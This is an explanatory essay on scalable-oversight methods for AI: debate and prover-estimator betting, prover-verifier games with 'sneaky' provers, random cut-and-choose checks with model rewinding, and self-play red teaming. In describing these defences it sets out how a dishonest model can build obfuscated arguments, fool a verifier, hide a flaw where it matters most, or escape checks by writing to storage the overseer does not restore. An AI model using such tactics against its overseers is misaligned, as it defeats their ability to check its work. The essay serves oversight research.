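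Naming the honest price is safest, but not always most profitable. *Bets*, a short discussion of wagers and probability, points out that a player facing a less informed opponent will name a price between their two estimates. If the first player knows that the chance is 0.9 and the opponent believes it is 0.5, the first player can name a price of 0.6. The opponent sells, and the first player pays 0.6 for a promise worth 0.9. Getting honest odds therefore requires an opponent who knows about as much as the player naming them.

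Even an opponent who knows nothing about the chances can profit from some bad prices. *On a Theorem of De Finetti, Oddsmaking, and Game Theory* (Heath and Sudderth, 1972) states de Finetti's result that odds on a full set of outcomes either fit some consistent set of probabilities or allow a sure win. Suppose someone prices a $1 bet on "rain" at $0.70 and a $1 bet on "no rain" at $0.40. The opponent sells them both bets for $1.10, pays out $1 whatever the weather, and keeps 10 cents. Prices of $0.70 and $0.30 rule out a sure win, but they are still wrong if the chance of rain is 0.9.

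### Betting on what a judge would conclude

A bet is hard to settle when no human can check the claim. Paul Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (2020, first written in 2014) suggests betting on a judge's opinion instead. In its example, Alice and Bob disagree about whether raising the minimum wage is a cost-effective way to fight poverty, and both want to convince Judy, who has little time. They bet on what Judy would believe after hearing them out. If one of them won't bet, Judy can close the case without listening to either.

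If Alice and Bob each think they have a two-thirds chance of convincing Judy, each will risk $20 to win $10. Judy can take both bets, hear the arguments, collect $20 from the loser and pay $10 to the winner. She keeps $10 whichever side she takes, so the payment doesn't bias her. Judy raises the stakes until Alice and Bob will bet at nearly the same odds, or until her profit covers the time it takes to listen. If they settle on nearly the same odds, she has an estimate of what she would have concluded if she had listened.

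The method saves more time when Alice and Bob also bet on the intermediate claims in their arguments. Judy then learns what she would have believed about many claims while examining only a few. Christiano proposes betting minutes of Judy's attention instead of dollars. To reduce the effect of luck, he would limit the amount risked on each of N similar claims to 1/√N of the total, or a tenth if there are 100 claims.

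One reader objected that the odds would depend on which side could take more risk. Christiano replied that it is enough for one side to risk the value of Judy's time, and that a budget of minutes from Judy can make this possible. The scheme needs one expert to argue for the truth, because if both want to mislead Judy in the same direction, neither will bet against the other.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

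Betting on subclaims also assumes that someone can tell which subclaim is wrong. In the human debates at OpenAI, dishonest debaters found arguments where both sides knew the conclusion was false but nobody could locate the error. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) give an example with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A number x is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known method for ordinary computers can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges, and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to factor x to show which one.

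If Bob guesses, he will rarely find the false claim. Suppose Alice splits each claim into ten, only one of the ten is false, and the debate goes through four such splits. Bob follows the false branch to the end once in 10,000 debates. A judge could reject all long arguments that Bob can't refute, but that would also exclude honest ones.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by letting Bob express his uncertainty as a probability. Alice, the prover, first says whether the main claim is true. Bob, the estimator, then gives the probability that it is. A random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each later round has five steps.

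1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims. A rule fixed in advance, such as a majority vote, determines how their answers combine.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, which can depend on the answers to earlier subclaims.
4. Random draws from Bob's probabilities give each subclaim an answer, and the rule combines these into a result M, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.
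5. Alice collects her winnings or pays her losses on the current claim, then picks a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and the human's answer takes the place of M. If p is Bob's probability for the current claim, Alice's payoff in round k is

rᵏ × a × (M − p),

where a is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". This is de Finetti's bet: Alice buys the claim at Bob's price, sells it or stays out. The rounds count down to 0 and r is less than 1, so later bets are worth more. Whatever Alice gains in total, Bob loses.

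Alice therefore chooses how to split each claim, which subclaim to pursue and which side of each bet to take, but not the odds or her role. Bob never has to find the flaw, as long as Alice cannot exploit his odds.

In an invented example, a claim is true if at least two of its three subclaims are true, and the debate splits once before the human makes a judgment. For this rule r is 2/3, so the opening reward is at most r² = 0.444, the bet on the main claim has a weight of 0.667, and the bet on a subclaim has a weight of 1.

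| Situation | Opening reward | Bet on main claim | Bet on subclaim | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, both honest | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| True claim, Bob lies to the end | 0.178 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.578 |
| True claim, Bob lies, then tells the truth | 0.178 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.578 |
| False claim, Alice lies, nobody can find the flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, all three subclaims are true but Bob gives the main claim only 40%. To stay consistent, he must also doubt the subclaims, and his best option is to give each 60%. Alice picks one and says "too low", the human finds that subclaim true, and she wins 0.4. If Bob instead gives the subclaims their correct probability of 100%, he contradicts his earlier 40%, and Alice wins 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.4 on the main claim. Lying leaves Bob 0.133 worse off in both cases.

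In the last row, two of the three subclaims are false, but neither player knows which two. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 1/3. If Alice picks a subclaim and says "too low", she wins 2/3 with probability 1/3 and loses 1/3 with probability 2/3, so she averages zero. She also averages zero if she says "too high". She would have earned 0.444 by admitting that the main claim was false.

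### What the theory guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each player. The first, completeness, protects an honest Alice. If she can answer every subclaim in her argument and the argument meets a stability condition, then whatever Bob does, she earns on average at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

where d is the number of splits and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. In the example ρ is 1.5, which gives the 0.444 in the table. Soundness limits a dishonest Alice. Whatever her strategy, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can hold her average reward across questions to

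P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small amount that Bob can reduce with more computation. Apart from η, Alice's maximum reward is proportional to how often she is right.

The stability condition limits how much Bob's errors on the subclaims can affect the main claim. Suppose his probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the rule then produces the wrong result with probability at most ρε, however his errors are related. With three subclaims and a majority rule, errors of 0.1 on each can shift the main claim's probability by at most 0.15.

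The 2025 version of the paper stated this condition differently. It measured Bob's errors given the answers to earlier subclaims, and it required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrank from the subclaims to the main claim. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an article introducing the protocol, gives the example of an argument where 90% confidence in each subclaim should give, say, 95% confidence in the main claim. This can happen when the errors are independent, in which case three subclaims at 90% make the main claim 97.2% likely.

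But Bob can link his errors by saying that exactly two subclaims are false in 15% of cases, with each pair equally likely. Each subclaim still has a 90% chance of being true, but the main claim now has only an 85% chance. A July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability, whatever the links between them, and allows ρ to exceed 1. It also sets r to 1/ρ, so that each later bet is large enough to offset what Bob gained by lying earlier.

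Stability is needed only for completeness. Without it, Alice still gains nothing by lying, but she may gain nothing by being honest either. If a correct proof has 100 steps, all of them necessary, Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be wrong. His probability for each step is then off by only 0.01, but his probability that the whole proof is correct is zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping this kind of debate for evidence that doesn't all depend on one step.

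Beth Barnes, who had worked with Christiano on the OpenAI experiments, praised the technical work but said the protocol doesn't solve the examples that first showed the problem. A proof that a test for primes works can be long and depend on every step, yet experts can quickly tell whether a proposed step is right. Barnes wants a protocol that can accept such an argument and still reject an obfuscated one. If an argument of either kind is unstable, this protocol gives no guarantee, and the honest debater has to find another argument.

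The soundness proof also doesn't provide a usable Bob. It shows that a fairly small program with good odds exists, but it builds that program step by step by correcting Bob's odds wherever Alice could exploit them, which requires the right answers to questions that nobody can check. Training would have to find the program instead. Bob's odds depend on Alice's strategy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update to Alice. The size of the program grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, so that number has to stay small.

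### An estimator who knows less

In the table, Alice earned nothing by lying because she didn't know where the flaw was. Suppose she does know, while Bob still gives each subclaim a one-third chance of being true. She can pick the true subclaim, say "too low" and win 0.667, more than the 0.444 she would get for an honest answer. Honesty would still be worthwhile if a truthful argument offered equally good bets, but the rules don't ensure that.

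Deeper debates make this worse because they shrink the reward for honesty. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the reward is 1/256, or about 0.004. If Alice can spot an error of one percentage point in Bob's final estimate, she earns 0.01, which is more than twice as much.

When a reader asked what happens if Alice can find a flaw that Bob can't, Irving replied that the guarantee depends on the players having similar abilities. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against. Irving suggests using similar models and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or the information she uses. Self-play supplies the similar models, but a developer would still have to give Bob that access.

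### Replacing the odds with a random check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposes a newer protocol that needs no odds. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and gives a definite answer to each. Bob calculates ρ, which measures how sensitive her argument is to wrong answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that one until a human can judge it.

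Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it, which is at least a quarter of the papers she cites. Checking one of those at random therefore exposes a false answer at least a quarter of the time, so ρ is 4. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false answer could decide the result. Bob would have to check all 50, and he can object that the argument is too sensitive.

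In general, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the result has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, ρ, and picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. This sum is called fractional block sensitivity, and it matches the revised stability condition. In the example with three subclaims, reversing any two answers changes the result, so each subclaim gets a weight of 1/2 and ρ is 1.5. If Alice is lying about the main claim, at least two of her answers are wrong, so Bob picks a wrong one at least two thirds of the time.

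Over d splits, Bob exposes a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three splits, this is 1/64, so a lying Alice may win most debates. But an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so the overseer can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses once. About 191 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching a lie. If each split produced 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim left after the third split would take about 970,000 human judgments.

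Bob no longer needs to know as much as Alice. He has to understand how her subclaims support the conclusion, but not which of them are true. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee in prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Each player has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the other does, which should make training easier.

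Sensitive arguments remain a problem. The paper proves that if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking questions can reliably succeed with far fewer than ρᵈ questions. In the example with 64 possibilities, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 questions, even when an honest Bob helps the judge. To need far fewer, a protocol would have to use some additional knowledge about how humans judge.

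### When the judge is wrong

All of these schemes end with a human judge's opinion. If the judge would accept a false claim 90% of the time, the best probability to name for it is 0.9, so honest betting produces odds that accurately reflect the judge's mistake.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's article, argued that a biased judge might make Bob's position impossible. Suppose a judge would accept "the drug is safe" 80% of the time and, asked separately, "the drug is unsafe" 40% of the time. If Bob matches the judge, his odds contradict each other because they add up to 120%. If he makes them add up to 100%, he must differ from the judge by at least 10 points on one claim, and Alice can choose that one. Since Alice writes the subclaims, she can look for wordings that have this effect.

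Irving agreed that systematic human error is a serious problem and said better protocols might correct only some of it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

Dependence between pieces of evidence can also mislead a judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a majority vote can turn a sensitive argument into a stable one if there is enough independent evidence for each basic claim. But if ten studies use the same faulty data, one error can overturn all ten, and the protocol has no way to check for such dependence. The vote therefore needs independent evidence for safety as well as stability, because without it a false claim can pass.

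### The first experiment

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models judged the final claims in place of humans. To approximate the order the theory requires, they updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch.

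Neither player learned much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and its prover barely changed from the original model. Results with the larger models were similarly erratic. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

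Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, and they argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their experiment can't settle that, because the models were weak, the debates were shallow and the judges' verdicts were noisy, any of which could have prevented learning. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

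The experiment also did not test whether an opponent's bets make an estimator honest. The estimator learned from the judging models' answers. When it gave probability p and the answer was y (either 0 or 1), its penalty was (y − p)². Like an opponent's bets, this penalty makes the true chance the best estimate, but it works without an opponent. Testing de Finetti's incentive would require training the estimator on what it loses to the prover.

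## Do the same devices work for provers and verifiers, and for red and blue teams?

Two debaters can trade places because they do the same job, but a prover and a verifier can't, because the verifier is the party the overseer trusts. An attacker and a defender also do different work, even when one model can do both. The overseer can still choose at random what the prover argues for, which outputs to check, or which model attacks.

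### Why the verifier has to commit first

In the original prover-verifier game, the prover always argues for "yes". Anil and colleagues reward the prover when the verifier answers "yes", and reward the verifier when it answers correctly, so the two cooperate if the right answer is "yes" and compete if it is "no". The prover and verifier are separate neural networks. The goal is a verifier that is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one.

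Whether the game rewards such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose "yes" is right half the time and the prover's penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover commits first to messages that reveal nothing, the verifier can do no better than p = 0.5, and the penalty is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the messages reveal the truth, p falls towards 0 whenever the answer is "no", and the penalty grows without limit. So the prover does best by revealing nothing. But if the verifier commits first to accepting only what it can check, the prover does best by giving a checkable argument whenever one exists.

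Anil and colleagues analysed eight possible orders in which the prover and verifier commit and the problem arrives. Every equilibrium gives a complete and sound verifier only when the verifier commits before anything else. If both players commit simultaneously, they can get stuck in an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover. Unlike the first player under the pie rule, a verifier that commits first has no reason to make the contest even, because its reward depends only on being right.

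In one test, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign in an image. It could look at only part of the image, and the prover suggested where. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still rejected almost every false claim. Another verifier, trained with a prover whose objective was always the right answer, accepted all of them.

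### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues added a form of random side assignment, in which a coin flip decides whether their single prover model is helpful or sneaky. The verifier is a separate model. In the main experiments, it was built with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then trains against that verifier. Its reward is highest when the verifier gives a high rating to a correct solution in the helpful role, or to a wrong solution in the sneaky role. Both models restart from their original weights each round, but the verifier's training examples include solutions from earlier provers, so it learns from the ones that fooled earlier verifiers.

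The coin flip is useful only if the verifier can't tell how it landed, because a verifier that recognises the sneaky style can score well without checking any mathematics. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could distinguish helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly, but by the last round it did little better than chance. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put playing the assigned role ahead of convincing the verifier. With that reward, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart, and later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool.

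A prover trained only to get the right answer became the most accurate but the hardest to check. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution to a grade-school problem, and they made nearly twice as many errors on this prover's solutions as on those of a less optimised model. Training with the prover-verifier game achieved about half of the gain in accuracy while keeping solutions as easy to check as the original model's. These results may not apply to experts with more time and harder material.

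When one model played both provers, the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared weights with the sneaky one. Sharing weights also made it harder to tell whether the verifier was improving. The sneaky prover needed longer to fool later verifiers, but this might have been because it was also trained as a helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers that were only sneaky, and these generally took longer to fool later verifiers too.

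### Later prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with small models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver for accuracy, then kept it fixed while a second model, the translator, rewrote its solutions. The translator had to keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong one in its sneaky role.

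The faithful translator was right on 56.9% of test problems, and the solver on 57.0%. A prover trained in a game like Kirchner and colleagues' was right on only 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of the gap. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Their design may have another benefit. The faithful translator must defend the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so a verifier can't identify every wrong solution by recognising the sneaky role. If the solver is 57% accurate, 43% of faithful translations would be wrong.

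Accuracy still conflicts with ease of checking. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the more accurate and efficient reasoning models tended to produce reasoning that was less useful to weaker models.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) have the prover answer the verifier's questions over several turns, rather than send one message as Anil and colleagues' prover does. In another version, the verifier questions two provers that have the same goal and can't communicate with each other. Unlike a prover and a verifier, these two provers can trade places without changing the game. In theory, a verifier that receives one message can check only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Extra turns raise this theoretical limit to PSPACE, and a second prover raises it to NEXP.

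Hammond and Adam-Day tested these games with GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a program met its specification or contained a subtle bug. When the games ran for several turns, accuracy was about 11% higher than for a verifier trained alone, whether there was one prover or two. With two provers, there were the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. However, a different training procedure also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so part of the original gain may have come from training the lone verifier badly.

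### Cut-and-choose with sealed copies

In cryptography, "cut-and-choose" is a random check on something that can't be inspected without spoiling it. The prover, who supplies it, commits to n sealed copies. The verifier picks one at random to leave sealed, opens the rest, and uses the sealed copy only if the others are good. If one copy is bad, it escapes detection with probability 1/n. If two or more are bad, the verifier always opens at least one of them, so the prover's chance of cheating successfully is at most 1/n.

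The supplier has a reason to be honest because it can't predict which copy the verifier will use. The verifier has to pick one fairly at random, but it doesn't need to prefer one copy over another, as someone choosing a slice of cake does.

*Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* (Lindell, 2015) applies cut-and-choose to two parties who want to compute something from their private data without revealing it. One party sends many encrypted copies of the program for the computation, and the other opens some to check that they are correct. Opening all but one of 100 copies would leave a cheat a 1% chance of success. Earlier protocols ran several unopened copies and took the majority result. They needed about 125 copies to reduce a cheat's chance to 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

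Lindell's protocol needs only 40 copies because a cheat succeeds only if every copy the other party runs is bad and every copy it opens is good, since opening a bad copy would reveal the cheating. If each copy has an even chance of being opened, the cheat has to guess the entire split in advance, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ for n copies.

A much weaker check may be enough to deter cheating. Aumann and Lindell (2009) argue that in many settings, it is sufficient to detect cheating with good probability. Suppose a cheat gains G if it escapes and loses L if caught. With n copies, cheating pays on average only if

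G/n > L(n − 1)/n,

or G > (n − 1)L. With ten copies, any penalty larger than a ninth of the gain makes cheating a losing bet. This assumes that the cheat cares about the penalty and has a realistic idea of the odds.

### Random checks on an AI's work

The method works only if the supplier fixes every copy before the draw, the copies are interchangeable, and checking takes little effort. An AI's finished outputs easily meet the first condition, because the overseer can save them all before choosing which to check.

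Even when its outputs are saved, a model that has to answer questions about them can adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) solves this by saving the model's state and restoring it before each question. If the overseer asks about claim 17, restores the model and asks about claim 52, the second answer can't depend on the first question. Restoring the model has the same effect as making it commit to all its answers in advance, and resembles cross-examining separate copies in debate. The guarantee fails if the model can write to storage that the overseer doesn't restore, such as an outside database.

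Interchangeability is harder to achieve. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 parts of a program and hides one serious flaw. Checking 50 parts at random finds it only 5% of the time. Unlike the copies used in cryptography, the parts of a program do different jobs, and a model trying to cause harm would put the flaw where it mattered most.

The time needed for checking also affects which version of the method makes sense. A cryptographer leaves one copy sealed to protect a secret, whereas an overseer can usually read any output but may not have time to read many. It is therefore more useful for the overseer to check a few outputs and rely on the rest, which works if a bad result requires many errors.

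Guan and colleagues therefore limit their method to robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the underlying answers is wrong. The model commits to an answer for every question that a human would otherwise have to judge. The verifier checks that the result follows from those answers, then checks a random sample of them. If a false result requires at least 5% of the answers to be wrong, 59 random checks will find an error 95% of the time.

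In an experiment, a small program for recognising handwritten digits stood in for the human judge. The largest computation needed about 67 million of the program's judgments, but the verifier asked for only about 76, with at most a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of accepting a false result. Checking about 76 answers can give that much certainty only if about 30% of the answers must be wrong before the result changes.

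Many important questions are much more fragile than that. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which proposes similar checks on a single prover, leaves open which realistic tasks are robust enough. It also assumes that the overseer can describe the computation, even if it is too long to carry out, which excludes tasks that people don't know how to do. The advantage of these checks over debate is that no second model has to be truthful.

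### One model as attacker and defender

A red team and a blue team can swap roles if one model learns both, as in *Chasing Moving Targets* by Liu and colleagues. Each role could reason out of its opponent's view. The attacker rewrote 26,000 starting requests, half harmful and half harmless, and won points if the defender gave a harmful response or refused a harmless request.

The attacker also earned a reward for preserving the purpose of the original request, which helped keep the mix balanced. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, only about 60% of its rewrites kept the original purpose.

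They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives results for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, on two collections of deceptively worded requests. Both trained versions also learned from ordinary conversations.

| Result | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
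| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play made the model safer on both collections, though the model refused slightly more harmless requests. On another test of harmful requests, self-play did about as well as training on fixed attacks (10.6% against 10.4%). Without the ordinary conversations, self-play made the model considerably worse at following general instructions.

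The attacker found a wider range of attacks against a changing defender than against a fixed one. Against the fixed defender, 86.3% of the attacks used the same tactic, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Self-play also let the defender practice against attacks that a fixed collection might not have contained.

Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt. If any prompt still produced a harmful response, the attacker would use it, and the defender would do better by refusing. "Safe" here is defined by the model that assigns the rewards, so the theorem can't rule out harm that this model misses. Separate judges found fewer harmful responses after training, which is evidence that the improvement was real.

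The proof requires both players to keep adapting, but it doesn't require them to share weights. The experiments compared self-play with training against fixed opponents, not with training two separate models together, so they support letting the attacker and defender adapt to each other but don't show that switching roles adds any benefit.

Later systems have taken both approaches. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses one model for both roles. An outside judge scores each response from 1 to 5, and the program converts the score into opposite rewards for attack and defence. The developer separately sets how much each role counts in training, and can favour the defender because the goal is a safe model rather than an even match. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds an evaluator as a third role and has the attacker face other defenders besides its usual opponent.

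Other developers use separate models for the players. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains two language models against each other, and *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker against a varied group of defenders. *GPT-Red* calls this self-play, although its attacker and defenders start from different models.

### Contests in which everyone does both jobs

Human security competitions have long had teams attack and defend at the same time. In an attack-and-defence contest, a format used for finals at the DEF CON security conference, every team runs its own copy of the same software, with the same flaws. Teams score by taking hidden markers from their opponents' systems while protecting their own. The organisers also check that each team's software still works, so a team can't defend itself by switching everything off. Harmless requests serve the same purpose in Liu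 and colleagues' game.

Every team has the same software and does both jobs, so neither a badly flawed program nor an easier role favours one team. A red-team exercise with fixed roles lacks this protection. If the red team breaks in 40% of the time, the red team may be very good, the blue team may be weak, or the system may be easy to attack.

Swapping roles helps, but a single swap can't separate skill at attacking from skill at defending. Suppose model A's attacks on model B succeed 40% of the time, and B's attacks on A succeed 20% of the time. A is stronger overall, but it could be better at attacking, at defending, or at both. In this example, testing each model against itself distinguishes these possibilities.

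| Attacker and defender | If A is only the better attacker | If A is only the better defender |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks B | 40% | 40% |
| B attacks A | 20% | 20% |
| A attacks A | 40% | 20% |
| B attacks B | 20% | 40% |

A combined score would rank model A above model B whether A is better only at attacking or only at defending, but a developer would act differently in each case. If A only attacks better, it is the better choice for testing other models, but it is no safer than B. If A only defends better, it is the safer model to release.

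### Shared blind spots

The example assumes that a model attacks itself as well as it would another equally strong model. That may be wrong in either direction. A model may fail to find the attacks it is unprepared for, which would make it look safer than it is. Or it may predict its own mistakes unusually well and exploit them.

Kirchner and colleagues found some evidence of the second problem. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool over successive rounds. They suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. Verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size worked better, while one a ten-thousandth of its size made training unstable. So a difference between the players can be useful even though it makes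 the contest less equal.

Testing with outside attackers can help find weaknesses that self-play missed. Liu and colleagues used an automated attacker, built from other models, that could converse over several turns. It succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-14B in 76% of cases and against the self-play version in 66%. Against the 7-billion-parameter model, its success rate fell only from 88% to 80%. Shared blind spots could explain why so many attacks still worked, but so could the training game's format, which allowed only one request and one response.

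Varied opponents make it less likely that all the models share the same weakness. In one experiment, *GPT-Red* trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then retested attacks found against one defender on the other eight. The retest shows whether a flaw is specific to one model or shared by many. A weakness common to all nine defenders and the attacker could still go unnoticed.

Using one model for both jobs also leaves the attacker's skills in the model the developer wants to release. With separate models, the developer can release the defender and keep the attacker for authorised testing, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* recommends.
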